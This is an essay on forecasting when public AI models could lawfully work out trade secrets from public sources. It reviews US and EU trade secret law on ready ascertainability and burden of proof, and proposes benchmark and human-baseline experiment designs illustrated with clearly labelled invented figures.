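# Forecasting when AI models can work out trade secrets from public information

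## What a trade secret is and how it can lawfully be reached

A trade secret is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that others neither know nor can easily find out by lawful means. Recipes, process settings, source code, customer lists and test results can all qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as it stays secret, but its holder has no claim against a rival who reaches the same information honestly. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* values the trade secrets of US businesses at about $5 trillion, more than their patents.

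How long a trade secret lasts therefore depends partly on the skill of outsiders. If a publicly available AI model could work out a secret from public sources in an afternoon, for a few dollars, anyone in the trade could do what once took a specialist team, and the secret might lose both its commercial value and its legal protection. Forecasting when that will happen requires defining what counts as "working out" a secret, measuring how well models do on comparable problems, and projecting the trend. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark built on current trade secrets, so any such forecast relies on tests in which models rediscover results that the testers already know.

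### The elements in law

Two American statutes matter most. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA) is a model law that almost every state has adopted, some with changes of their own. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which Congress passed in 2016, lets holders sue in federal court under nearly the same rules. Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, a trade secret litigator's review of most of the available US cases on the point, counts four elements in both:

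1. The holder uses reasonable security measures.
2. The information has some value to competitors because it is secret.
3. The information is not generally known.
4. The information is not readily ascertainable through proper means.

Courts require reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, not every possible precaution. Kilpatrick's *Gen AI*, a law firm article, describes a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a half-built DuPont methanol plant to learn the process inside. The court held that DuPont had no duty to put a roof over the construction site.

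Judges often confuse "generally known" with "readily ascertainable." Graves proposes that courts read the statutes as separating what people in a field know from what they could easily learn. Under his proposal, information is generally known when it exists as a whole in at least one public industry source, such as a product, a patent filing or a conference paper. It is readily ascertainable when no single source has all of it, but someone could easily collect it from several, and people in the field would reasonably recognize that those sources together disclose the secret. Courts have not settled on this reading. The official comment to the UTSA says only that information is readily ascertainable if it appears in "trade journals, reference books, or published materials."

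Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of American case law, a secret is not readily ascertainable merely because someone could in theory rebuild it from scattered published references. Holders can also own a "combination" secret, in which every component is public and the value lies in how they fit together. Graves accepts such secrets where the parts work as a unit, but he is suspicious of claims that a plaintiff has assembled for a lawsuit by listing whatever common design elements the two sides' products share.

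Ready ascertainability is the element that an AI model can change most directly. A holder may take every precaution to keep information secret and still lose trade secret protection because outsiders have become better at working it out.

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily access it, either "as a body" or in the precise configuration of its components. So in Europe too, a combination can be secret even if each of its parts is public. The directive allows independent discovery. It also allows anyone to observe, study, take apart or test a product they lawfully hold, unless a valid legal duty, such as a contractual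 one, restricts them.

### Lawful routes, theft and leaks

The definition of "improper means" in the U.S. Code (2021) covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. Theft of a trade secret can also be a federal crime when the information relates to a product in interstate or foreign commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

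Reverse engineering means starting from a product and working backward to how someone made it. The UTSA's official comments, in the copy hosted by WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization), cite a 1974 case about a camera that its maker sold and leased without restriction. Engineers could extract the alleged secrets from the camera in several days, and the court refused relief. Independent derivation doesn't require such a product, because a researcher reaches the same result through their own work, without access to the secret.

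Neither route necessarily ends the secret. A rival who succeeds can keep quiet and, as Sprankling puts it, functionally becomes a co-owner. Similarly, under the UTSA comments, a person whose reverse engineering is long and expensive can hold a trade secret in the result. If one laboratory derives a competitor's process with a private AI system, the market therefore changes a little, and the secret's legal status may not change at all. The holder faces a bigger threat when everyone in the field can easily derive the secret, so public models matter more here than the best unreleased ones.

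Whether a leaked trade secret stays protected can depend on how far it has spread. Kilpatrick contrasts two cases. A California court found that a program was no longer protected after hundreds of websites had posted it. But a federal court in New Jersey continued to protect software information that had appeared briefly on sites in Korea and Japan, because the postings were too obscure or short-lived to inform likely competitors.

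Collecting public information by machine can still be unlawful. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2024), a federal appeals court held that scraping millions of insurance quotes from an open website was improper means, although any visitor could look up a single quote. At an earlier stage of the case, the court had reasoned that a robot can collect more than any human practicably could. The defendants had also copied Compulife's copyrighted code to get the quotes, so the ruling may not apply to an AI model that reads patents and journal articles in the ordinary way. Even so, showing that a model used only public pages is not always enough to defeat a misappropriation claim.

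### How courts have judged ease

Neither statute defines "readily." Courts have mostly looked at the time, effort and expense an outsider would need, and several have adopted the dictionary definition, "without much difficulty." The cases Graves collects illustrate the range better.

In *Weins v. Sporleder* (1997), the secret was a livestock feed supplement. Witnesses testified that microscopy could determine the formula of a feed product in twenty minutes, and that a chemical analysis would take at most four or five days and cost about $27. The ingredients were available on the open market, and the industry commonly combined them this way. South Dakota's supreme court reversed a judgment for the holder.

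*Northern Electric v. Torma* (2004) reached the opposite result. An Indiana appeals court disagreed with the trial court and held that a compilation of data on servo motors could be a trade secret even though much of the data came from manufacturers' manuals and the internet. The compilation had taken more than seven years, including at least 1,892 hours spent organizing the data.

The $27 in *Weins* is what an outsider would pay to reach the secret, while the 1,892 hours in *Torma* are what the holder spent building it. The holder's effort is often a fair stand-in for an outsider's, but the two can differ. In 2012, a federal court applying Virginia law said that heavy spending on development does not save a secret if it is easy to obtain. A forecast has to track the time and money an outsider would need, since better AI tools can reduce them.

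Other cases in Graves's collection fill in the ground between them.

| Case | Information | Evidence on an outsider's time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wilson v. Fairbury* (1971) | Cooked bacon bits | 8 to 10 hours for a former employee; under a week for an expert | No trade secret |
| *Kubik v. Hull* (1974) | Product design | At least 30 hours, perhaps 4 months | Trade secret |
| *Pressure Science v. Kramer* (1976) | Metal seal | A few months | Judgment for the defendants |
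| *Flotec v. Southern Research* (1998) | Product dimensions | A few hours for skilled engineers | No trade secret |
| *Gibraltar v. Pinnacle* (2016) | Industrial lubricant blend | Hours, or days to weeks: the experts disagreed | Appeals court reversed a summary judgment for the defence |

A cut-off is hard to derive from these two decisions. The court in *Kubik* protected a design that would take thirty hours to four months to work out, but the court in *Pressure Science* did not protect a seal that would take a few months. Both decisions predate the 1979 text of the UTSA and involve different states and facts, so perhaps nobody should expect them to be consistent.

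The statutes don't say how many hours of work make information too hard to find to be "readily ascertainable," and Graves thinks courts should not set a number. He regards time limits as left over from the days when a rival had to leaf through phone books. That seems right for collecting documents. It works less well when no set of documents contains the answer and someone has to calculate or experiment, because time and money are then most of what separates an easy problem from a hard one. The phrase's vagueness was already a concern in 1983, when California was considering the UTSA. A letter to the bill's sponsor asked whether "readily ascertainable" meant six months of research by one trained person, one week by a large corporate research department, or a glance at standard references. California dropped the phrase from its definition of a trade secret.

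### Who has to prove it

Proving that nobody could easily have found something out is difficult, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden of proof. The leading recent decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026). Both companies make radio-frequency power equipment for computer chip fabrication. Three senior engineers left Comet for XP in 2018, taking thousands of confidential files. In nine days, they delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new product lines. A jury awarded Comet $40 million.

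The appeals court threw out the judgment in July 2026 because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. Under the DTSA, the holder must prove that they were not. The dissenting judge agreed that the instruction was wrong but considered the error harmless. In September, Comet applied to the Supreme Court for more time and attached the Ninth Circuit opinion, so it may take the case further.

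The more useful part of the ruling for forecasting is its test, because a controlled experiment can help show what an expert could have learned, though not what the engineers did in 2018. Ready ascertainability depends on what another expert in the field could have learned by proper means, not on what the defendant actually did. Even if XP had stolen every file, it could still have argued that a competent engineer would have worked out the same information from patents. The Nevada Supreme Court reached the same view in 2018, though a Texas appeals court in 2012, applying older common law, considered only how the defendant had actually obtained the information.

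The evidence in *Comet* also shows which information tends to be harder to work out. XP's expert testified that public patents, product bulletins and the inside of competitors' boxes revealed dimensions, configurations and certain design concepts. Comet replied that nobody could learn manufacturing variation, material properties or the strategy behind its design choices that way, and its expert called the company's performance test data "the key" to choosing the right components. An AI model working from public sources could probably work out a product's layout well before it could work out the results of years of private measurement.

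In California, by contrast, the defendant carries the burden because the issue is an affirmative defence. The Ninth Circuit also read California law as requiring the defendant to have actually obtained the information lawfully. Graves rejects that reading, as did the drafters of the state's model jury instruction.

The jury in *Comet* had to decide whether the information was a trade secret at the time of the misappropriation. By that logic, the abilities of a model released in 2028 would be weak evidence about a theft in 2026. A court would want to know what experts could have done with the tools available when the theft took place. Courts have not yet settled whether those tools include AI.

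### Models, agents, cutoffs and benchmarks

A language model is a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. It can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word, but the weights are not a searchable archive. A public model is one that anyone can use, through a free or paid service or by downloading the weights.

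Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing published is in its training data. A model with a June 2025 cutoff cannot have learned in training from a patent first published that September, but it could still find the patent with a search engine. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools of this kind. It can search, open documents and run code, then use the results in its next step, sometimes for hours.

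A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different models or one model under different conditions. For each task in a trade secret benchmark, testers would give the model some public material and ask for a result that they know and the model has not seen.

### Four ways to output a secret

In an invented example, a lens maker keeps secret the temperature schedule it uses to cure a scratch-resistant coating. Someone asks a public model for a schedule, and the model gives the correct one. This could have happened in at least four ways.

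The model may be recalling the schedule from a former employee's forum post that was in its training data. If the post is still online, an agent may have found it there. If nobody ever posted the schedule, the model may have assembled it from two patents, a supplier's data sheet and a conference talk that each contain part of it. Or those parts may not be public either, and the model may have derived the schedule from polymer chemistry, perhaps with a simulation or a few laboratory trials that the user ran on its advice.

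The user sees the same answer however the model reached it, but the implications for the secret differ. Recall and online search expose a leak that has already happened, and the remedy is to find the leak. Kilpatrick argues that training data seldom contains live trade secrets, since it comes largely from public sources, and that a user would not know where in the data to look. This argument is reasonable for recall, but it is less reassuring for agents that can search patiently, and it hardly applies to assembly or derivation. The firm also asserts that generative AI does not "reliably" ascertain trade secrets, but it offers no measurements, and its article dates from April 2025. The firm reported that no court had by then held that generative AI had stripped a secret of protection.

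Kilpatrick has a better point about verification. A chatbot asked for the Coca-Cola recipe may well produce one, but the user cannot confirm that it is right. A model's answer is a guess until someone tests it. Testing is cheap for some secrets, and the rival in the example can simply coat a lens and try to scratch it. For others, testing may cost more than the rest of the work combined. Any estimate of what it costs to reach a secret should therefore include testing.

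Assembly fits Graves's definition of ready ascertainability most closely. Sprankling also expects AI to have its first effects there, and he uses customer lists as his example. In one case he cites, a fireworks company had found its likely customers through efforts that included hundreds of hours of cold calls, and the court held that the customers' identities were not readily ascertainable. He thinks an AI system could probably now produce a customer list quickly without the calls.

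The law on derivation is less clear. A single person who derives a secret has done nothing wrong, and the information remains a trade secret. If derivation becomes easy for everyone, the information may count as readily ascertainable, depending on which definition a court adopts. Under Graves's wording it might not, since no collection of public sources discloses the answer. The jury instruction in *Comet* was broader and covered information that others could have "developed" or "reverse-engineered" without significant difficulty, effort or expense. The Ninth Circuit faulted that instruction for putting the burden on the wrong party but did not criticize this part of it. The commercial effect is much less doubtful, because a process that any competitor can derive in a week gives its owner about a week's lead, regardless of its legal status.

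The forecast covers assembly and derivation, so the measurement has to exclude recall and online search. Otherwise the score will reflect how much has leaked rather than what models can work out. Derivation can't be perfectly separated from recall, because a strong hint in the training data can make a hard derivation easy.

Holders of trade secrets have the most obvious use for such a forecast. A company choosing between a twenty-year patent and secrecy would like to know whether the secret will last five years. Courts also need to know when a secret could be worked out from public information, because the answer can affect damages, which can be large. Comet's damages rested on the research and development costs that XP had avoided, and the appeals court noted that the jury would have had to award less if parts of the secrets were readily ascertainable. AI developers have an interest both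 because their own training methods are trade secrets and because their products may expose other people's. Security planners could use the forecast to decide which secrets are still worth protecting against theft. Guarding a file for ten years makes little sense if competitors will be able to derive its contents in two, and the money may be better spent protecting test data that no public source can replace.

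## Setting the threshold and measuring what skilled people can do

A secret may be hard to work out for an engineer with a search engine but easy for one who also has a public model. To measure when a secret becomes easy to work out, forecasters therefore have to decide whose ability counts and how much success is enough. They also need to know what skilled people could already do without AI to tell what the model has changed.

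### Whose ability counts

Sprankling expects courts to eventually judge whether information is easy to find by what AI can find. In his view, they based the current test on human limits. A court would expect a competitor to read the relevant trade journals, but not to search the entire internet. An AI model can do that search with little time or effort, so he considers this change inevitable.

The main obstacle to this argument is the Restatement's rule that a "theoretical possibility" of piecing a secret together from scattered references is not enough. Sprankling answers that the rule made sense because a person would need a lot of time and money to find and combine the references. If one AI system can combine them quickly, another system with similar training and data could presumably do the same.

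Some of the cases Graves collects support him, because judges have protected information on the ground that finding it would be tedious. In a 2016 criminal case, a federal judge in California accepted that someone could in theory trace a circuit with a multimeter, but thought that tracing thousands of connections would take far too long. In 2011, a federal court in New York protected a customer list partly because a rival might have had to cold-call hundreds of thousands of businesses. AI can make this kind of work quick when it consists of reading and sorting, but a person still has to measure a circuit by hand.

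Other judges have been less willing to take new tools into account. In 2022, a federal court in Illinois rejected the argument that "the power of search engines" made the names of key decision-makers at a company's clients readily ascertainable. The company had used confidentiality agreements to keep the names secret, and the court was not persuaded by how easily a former employee who knew the industry could find them. A court that takes this view of search engines may also be slow to accept that a chatbot makes information readily ascertainable.

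The Restatement's rule and Sprankling's prediction conflict less than they seem to. Someone who already knows a secret can often find its parts in the literature, so a rule that counted such reconstructions would leave few combination secrets protected. The word "theoretical" probably excludes these reconstructions. But discovery is a practical possibility if a model that doesn't know the secret works it out in most attempts, for a few dollars each, though one success in a thousand attempts would not be enough to show this.

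The wider definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) supports the same conclusion. It requires information to be valuable and secret enough to give its holder an actual or potential economic advantage over others. A fact that every rival can get from a cheap AI subscription gives no such advantage, so the definition allows AI's abilities to be considered, provided that someone has evidence of them.

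Sprankling offers little evidence of that kind. His most striking example is the Coca-Cola formula. The company publishes a list of ingredients that groups the flavourings together, and researchers had identified various aroma compounds in colas before modern AI. He concludes that an advanced program "might well" duplicate the formula with ease, but he describes no attempt to do it. He also concedes that a trade secret loses protection this way only when a court rules that it has. Many secrets that AI could work out will survive in practice because nobody has challenged them.

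Trade secret lawyers mostly share his expectation. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), John Marsh of the firm Bailey Cavalieri said many of his colleagues believe that the customer list is "on borrowed time" as a trade secret. David Almeling of O'Melveny & Myers was more careful in Law360's *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works* (2025), saying there would be "an argument" that a soft drink's formula is readily ascertainable if someone could get it by typing non-secret inputs into an AI system. In the National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025), the firm Robinson & Cole warned that courts may reach the same conclusion.

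Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden thinks AI will raise the standard for trade secret protection, as she thinks the internet did. She told Bloomberg Government that commentators in the 1990s had feared the internet would destroy trade secrets. These are informed guesses from people paid to advise clients on the question, and none of them cites a measurement.

Avery Williams of McKool Smith said it would be hard to claim that a secret wasn't readily ascertainable if someone "coding in his basement using Claude" could work it out. A team of research scientists with a model adapted for the job would be "a totally different story," he said. A test should therefore use public models and record how much skill and money each result took. The matter is still open, but in March 2026 Williams said he would be surprised if courts had not begun to address such questions within six months.

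If courts decide that AI ability counts, trials will become harder to run. Sprankling points out that a holder who generated a secret with AI may have to prove that no publicly available system would produce it from a similar prompt. He suggests that the holder could cite the prompt's complexity, since ChatGPT-4 accepted up to 25,000 words and nobody is likely to write the same 25,000 words again. That defence looks weak, because a rival needs only some prompt that leads to the same answer, and an agent can now gather much of the background itself. Success rates over many differently worded attempts would be better evidence for either side.

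### Could have found it, or did

A benchmark can only show that someone could have worked out a secret, so it is weak evidence in a court that considers only what the defendant did.

In *MEI-GSR Holdings, LLC vs. Peppermill Casinos, Inc* (2018), the Nevada Supreme Court looked at what was possible even though the defendant had behaved badly. In July 2013, the Grand Sierra Resort caught Ryan Tors, an employee of the rival Peppermill casino, using a key to get into its slot machines. He wanted their "par values," the theoretical percentage of the money played that each machine keeps. State regulators found that Peppermill executives had condoned this since 2011, but found no evidence that Peppermill had used the numbers to adjust its own machines. Peppermill agreed to a $1 million fine.

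Grand Sierra then sued. It asked the judge to tell the jury that information is not readily ascertainable if the defendant acquired it improperly, even if others could have duplicated it lawfully. The judge refused. Many witnesses testified that they could calculate the par values by methods that may count as reverse engineering, and the jury decided that Grand Sierra had not proved otherwise.

The Nevada Supreme Court upheld the verdict for Peppermill, even though Peppermill had taken the numbers with a slot machine key. Under the state's statute, the question was whether "the public or any other persons" could readily ascertain the information, so the court looked beyond Peppermill's own conduct. Grand Sierra had to pay $963,483 of Peppermill's legal fees.

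A Texas appeals court took the opposite view in 2012, in *Reliant v. Cornerstone*, a dispute over one company's analysis of which acute care facilities to acquire. The defendants argued that they could have found the information online or by talking to people in the industry. As Graves quotes the ruling, the question was not "How could he have secured the knowledge?" but "How did he?" Under that rule, even a perfect benchmark score would be irrelevant unless the defendant had used the model.

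The two courts applied different ideas of what trade secret law is for. If it protects property, a court must first ask whether the holder had anything to own, and information that any competitor could easily get doesn't qualify. If it punishes dishonest conduct, a thief shouldn't escape liability just because they could have got the information honestly. Graves prefers the property view. The Texas rule also has some merit, which will become more obvious as public models improve, because more people who steal files will be able to hire an expert afterwards to show that a model could have produced the contents.

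For now, the Nevada approach seems to be gaining ground. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Comet*, and Texas has since adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, so Graves thinks its courts might now decide differently. New Jersey is an exception because its statute bars anyone who misappropriates a trade secret from arguing in defence that proper means of acquiring it existed at the time. Graves reads this as still allowing a defendant to use published material to show that there was never a secret, but not to argue that it could have reached a valid secret independently. On that reading, a test might help a defendant in New Jersey if the model assembled the secret from published sources, but might not if the model derived it.

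Even where judges admit this kind of evidence, a jury may discount it. In a 2009 case, a federal court in Texas let an expert testify that a product could be reverse engineered, but remarked that the defendants' failure to do it would "quite forcefully undercut" his opinion. Jurors may also hold the use of AI against a defendant. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, describes an empirical study by its author and two co-authors that strongly suggests such a bias. Judges and jurors in the study seemed more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant had used AI to get the secret.

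### The patent comparison

Patent law handles a similar problem with an imaginary "person having ordinary skill in the art." Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to this person before the application date. Courts compare the invention with what was already public (the prior art) and consider how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. They often ask whether that worker would have had a reason to combine earlier sources, which can come from another field if they are reasonably pertinent to the problem the invention addresses. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *KSR v. Teleflex*, judges have applied the test flexibly, and a combination of familiar elements that yields only predictable results is likely to be obvious.

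Graves advises against borrowing patent law's test for trade secret cases at all, although it would be easy to give the test's imaginary person a public model and ask the same questions about a trade secret. His first, practical reason is that judges insist on keeping the two bodies of law apart. He says that citing patent law in a trade secret case is like citing the law of Canada or Australia.

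He also argues that the two tests set different bars. Obviousness depends on whether someone would have thought of the invention, whereas ready ascertainability depends only on whether someone could easily gather the information. A trade secret is therefore easier to defeat than a patent. The Ninth Circuit said in a 1995 case about a fried chicken recipe that the threshold for ready ascertainability "is not a high one." Many trade secrets, such as customer lists, can't be patented at all.

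His argument is persuasive as advice to courts, but a tester can still use the idea of an ordinary skilled worker when deciding whom to recruit. Patent law presumes that this imaginary person knows all the relevant prior art, while real engineers have read only a fraction of it. A baseline built from real people will therefore tend to be lower than the patent standard, and a model that can search a large archive comes somewhat closer to that standard.

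### A threshold with six settings

A claim such as "AI can now work out coating formulas" is too vague to test. To turn it into a threshold, the tester has to fix six settings before seeing any results.

1. The class of secret. "Curing schedules for lens coatings" is a usable class. "Industrial know-how" is not, because it mixes secrets that are visible in a product with secrets that exist only in private test records.
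2. Access to sources. The model may work closed-book, with no searching; with frozen retrieval, searching only material dated before the answer appeared; or on the live web. Frozen retrieval usually suits a forecast best, because a model on the live web may simply find a leak.
3. Budget. This covers everything an outsider would spend, including model fees, staff time and laboratory trials. The Indiana Supreme Court held in 1993 that a secret can qualify for protection if duplicating it takes a "substantial investment of time, expense, or effort." Nevada's court, on the other hand, refused to limit ready ascertainability to what a person can see at a glance. A budget meant to track the law should fall somewhere in between.
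4. Number of attempts. This is how many answers the model may offer for each secret before the tester counts it as a failure.
5. Closeness of match. Courts disagree about how close is close enough. A federal court in Illinois held in 1985 that demanding an exact duplicate of a customer list would be unreasonable, but a federal appeals court in 2011 was willing to protect a document that may have differed only trivially from public versions.
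6. Success rate. This is the share of secrets in the class that the model must reach, or the share of attempts if the test concerns a single secret.

The number of attempts can change a result substantially. If a model has a 15% chance of working out a secret on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. But a 15% average over twenty secrets could mean that the model always solves three of them and never solves the other seventeen. In that case, ten attempts would still give 15%. A tester should therefore report results for each secret separately. Extra attempts also help much less if the user can't tell which answer is right.

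This invented example shows how much the verdict depends on the settings. Suppose a tester has 40 curing schedules for lens coatings. A public model with frozen retrieval gets $200 and ten attempts per schedule, and an answer counts if every temperature is within 5°C of the true value. The tester has decided that the class is reproducible if the model works out at least 50% of the schedules. It works out 18, or 45%, so the class is judged not reproducible. Each row below changes only one of these settings.

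| Setting changed | From | To | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18 of 40 (45%) | Not reproducible |
| Class of secret | All curing schedules | Single-stage schedules only | 13 of 20 (65%) | Reproducible |
| Access to sources | Frozen retrieval | Live web | 27 of 40 (68%) | Reproducible |
| Budget per secret | $200 | $2,000 | 23 of 40 (58%) | Reproducible |
| Attempts per secret | 10 | 20 | 21 of 40 (53%) | Reproducible |
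| Closeness of match | Within 5°C | Within 15°C | 26 of 40 (65%) | Reproducible |
| Required success rate | 50% | 40% | 18 of 40 (45%) | Reproducible |

Relaxing any one setting reverses the result for the same model. A company that sells AI and a company that owns coating secrets could therefore both run this test honestly and publish opposite conclusions. This is a good reason to publish the settings before the run and to report results for more than one budget and success rate.

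The original verdict is also uncertain. With only 40 schedules, a result of 45% is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%, which includes the 50% bar. A stricter tester could require the whole range to be above the bar, and the model would then need at least 27 of the 40.

The choice of success rate depends on who is asking. For court use, the civil standard of proof doesn't justify setting it at 50%. That standard usually requires a party to prove its claims more likely than not, which describes how sure a jury must be of a fact, not what share of experts must be able to find a secret. A jury could be quite certain that only 30% of engineers would succeed, and it would still have to decide whether 30% makes the secret readily ascertainable.

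A holder concerned about commercial risk may want a much lower threshold. If ten rivals each have an independent 10% chance of working out a secret, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The closest historical model for measuring what skilled outsiders can do is the Nth Country Experiment. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran it in the 1960s to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from published information. The "Nth country" was the next country to acquire nuclear weapons, whichever that might be.

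The laboratory gave the problem to three young physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Pipkorn left before the end. They could read only publicly available literature, and they had some computing and technical support. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff sent back an estimate of the result.

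The project ran from 1964 to 1967 and took about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Weapons experts at the laboratory then assessed the design and apparently judged it credible, though the government has released the 1967 summary report only with heavy deletions.

The significance of the result is open to dispute. The physicists produced a design on paper, and nobody built or tested it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons work depends heavily on know-how that people pass on in person and never fully write down, and a paper exercise can't measure that know-how. The staff who estimated the experimental results may also have helped more than anyone intended, since a real outsider would have had to pay for those experiments and would sometimes have got them wrong. Because of the deletions, outside readers can't check how the experts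 reached their verdict.

The laboratory also ran only one team, so the experiment could show that success was possible, but not how often other teams would succeed. By the same method that gives the range of 31% to 60% above, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 100%.

Even so, much of the design is worth copying. The laboratory chose capable people with no access to the secret, limited them to public sources, recorded their effort, and had people who knew the answer judge the result. A trade secret baseline needs all of that, with more participants and with feedback that is as hard to get as it would be in practice.

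### Building a practitioner baseline

A practitioner baseline is the share of skilled people who work out a secret from public sources within a stated time and budget. The procedure proposed here has no published precedent.

The tester first has to decide which field to recruit from, and the obvious choice may be too narrow. In a 1995 case that Graves describes, a company claimed a trade secret in using a certain type of machine to make wood mouldings for doors. A Washington appeals court held that the relevant industry was woodworking in general, because people throughout it could profit from the process. By the same logic, a baseline for lens coatings should include people who coat phone screens or car headlights. The tester should recruit ordinary practitioners, with a few specialists at most, and pay a bonus for success, because people who have no reason to try hard will make a secret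 look safer than it is.

The tester should next exclude anyone who has worked for the holder, supplied it or signed a confidentiality agreement with it, both to protect the result and to keep those people out of legal trouble. The remaining recruits should write down their best guess before they read anything. If someone with no link to the holder gets the answer right at once, the tester should keep that result. One such answer may be a lucky guess, but several would suggest that people in the field already know the secret.

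Everyone then needs the same sources, the same brief and the same number of hours. A tester might allow 40 hours over two weeks, plus a small sum for materials and trials. Participants should search a large archive themselves, with the same cut-off date as the model's, rather than receive documents chosen by someone who knows the answer, because choosing the right ten patents is often most of the work. A federal court in California dealt with a related problem in *Atmel v. Information Storage* (1999), when it restricted the testimony of an expert who had read only the literature that lawyers had selected for him.

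The test should also limit feedback. If participants can submit unlimited answers and are told each time that they are wrong, the tester is in effect running free experiments for them, as the Livermore staff did. Each participant should get the same fixed number of submissions as the model and should pay for any physical trial out of the budget.

Finally, the tester should record when each person succeeds. In an invented baseline, 5 of 12 practitioners work out a lens maker's curing schedule, after 6, 11, 19, 27 and 38 hours. The other seven run out of time at 40 hours. The baseline is then 8% at ten hours, 25% at twenty and 42% at forty. Reporting only the last figure would hide how few people could do it in a day. The seven who failed might have succeeded with more time, so the tester can't give an average time to success for the whole group.

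With only 12 people, the 42% is also a rough estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well. With an observed share p̂, a sample of n people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 successes out of 12, the Wilson interval is (0.577 ± 0.322) / 1.320, or about 19% to 68%. So anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds of the field might be able to work out the secret in a week. With 21 successes out of 50, the share would still be about 42%, but the interval would narrow to about 29% to 56%. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly for small samples. If nobody out of 12 succeeded, it would put the true rate at exactly 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 24%.

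### Three arms

A baseline without AI can't show what AI adds, so the full experiment needs three groups: people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. The tester randomly assigns people to one of the first two groups. Nobody can attempt the same secret twice, because what they learned the first time would carry over.

The test arm in which people work without AI measures the human standard that courts have mostly used so far. This arm is becoming difficult to run because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results and many engineers use a model all day. The tester will probably need to supply and monitor computers that block AI tools. Participants who are used to AI may also do worse without it than engineers did ten years ago, which would make the secret look harder to work out than it used to be.

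The arm in which people use AI comes closest to measuring what a competitor could do today. If courts accept AI as an ordinary tool of the trade, this arm should carry the most legal weight, because the statutes concern people who could profit from the information, and those are mostly competitors with skilled staff.

Testing the AI alone shows what happens when the user has no skill to contribute. The model gets the brief, the archive and a fixed set of tools, and nobody steers it. Testers can afford many more model runs than human participants. A hundred runs of one model give a precise estimate for that model on that secret, but they are not equivalent to testing a hundred engineers, and they provide little evidence about the next model or secret.

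Continuing the invented example, suppose that 9 of 12 people with AI (75%) reach the schedule, against 5 of 12 without it. The observed difference is large, but it could be due to chance. The Wilson interval for the AI group runs from about 47% to 91%, which overlaps the other group's. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap this big would occur about one time in five if AI made no difference. The tester would need about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

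Suppose also that the model alone succeeds in 10 of 40 runs, or 25%. That is the lowest success rate of the three, but the model may cost far less per success. The 12 people without AI worked a total of 381 hours, which at an invented rate of $100 an hour comes to $38,100, or $7,620 per success. If a model run costs $15 and a trial coating to check the answer costs $50, each of the model's successes costs $260, so a rival could get 29 of them for the price of one success by a person without AI.

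That comparison depends on trials being cheap. If checking an answer cost $5,000 instead of $50, each success by the model would cost about $20,000, because three out of every four trials would fail. Each success by people without AI would cost about $12,600, assuming that the five successful participants needed only one trial each and that the others never submitted an answer. A low success rate matters much more when mistakes are expensive to spot. The tester should therefore report cost per success alongside the success rate for every arm, with the cost of checking shown separately.

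## Choosing secrets to test without giving them away

Current trade secrets would make the best test items, because their holders know the answer and a model should never have seen it. But holders have good reasons not to share them, which may be why nobody appears to have published a benchmark built on them. Some company may have run such a test privately. Everyone else has to use substitutes: former secrets that have since become public, unpublished research results, results published after a model's training cutoff, and knowledge deliberately removed from a model. All of these give somewhat inaccurate estimates of what a model can work out, some too high and others too low.

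### Live secrets and hosted models

Testing a model on a live secret measures exactly the ability being forecast. The test needs little computing, but it takes time from the few people who know the secret and from their lawyers. The result can mislead because the holder usually picks the secrets and marks the model's answers. A company that wants to hear that its secrets are safe can pick the ones that are hardest to work out and mark near misses as failures.

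Most of the best public models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending text to another company. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* describes two American decisions that show why this is risky. In one, *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a woman without a lawyer claimed that OpenAI had misappropriated AI development frameworks she had created with ChatGPT. The court dismissed her trade secret claim because she had not alleged any steps to keep the frameworks secret, and building them in ChatGPT necessarily meant sharing them with OpenAI. The court relied on a Supreme Court rule that holders of a secret lose their property right in it if they reveal it to people who have no duty to protect it.

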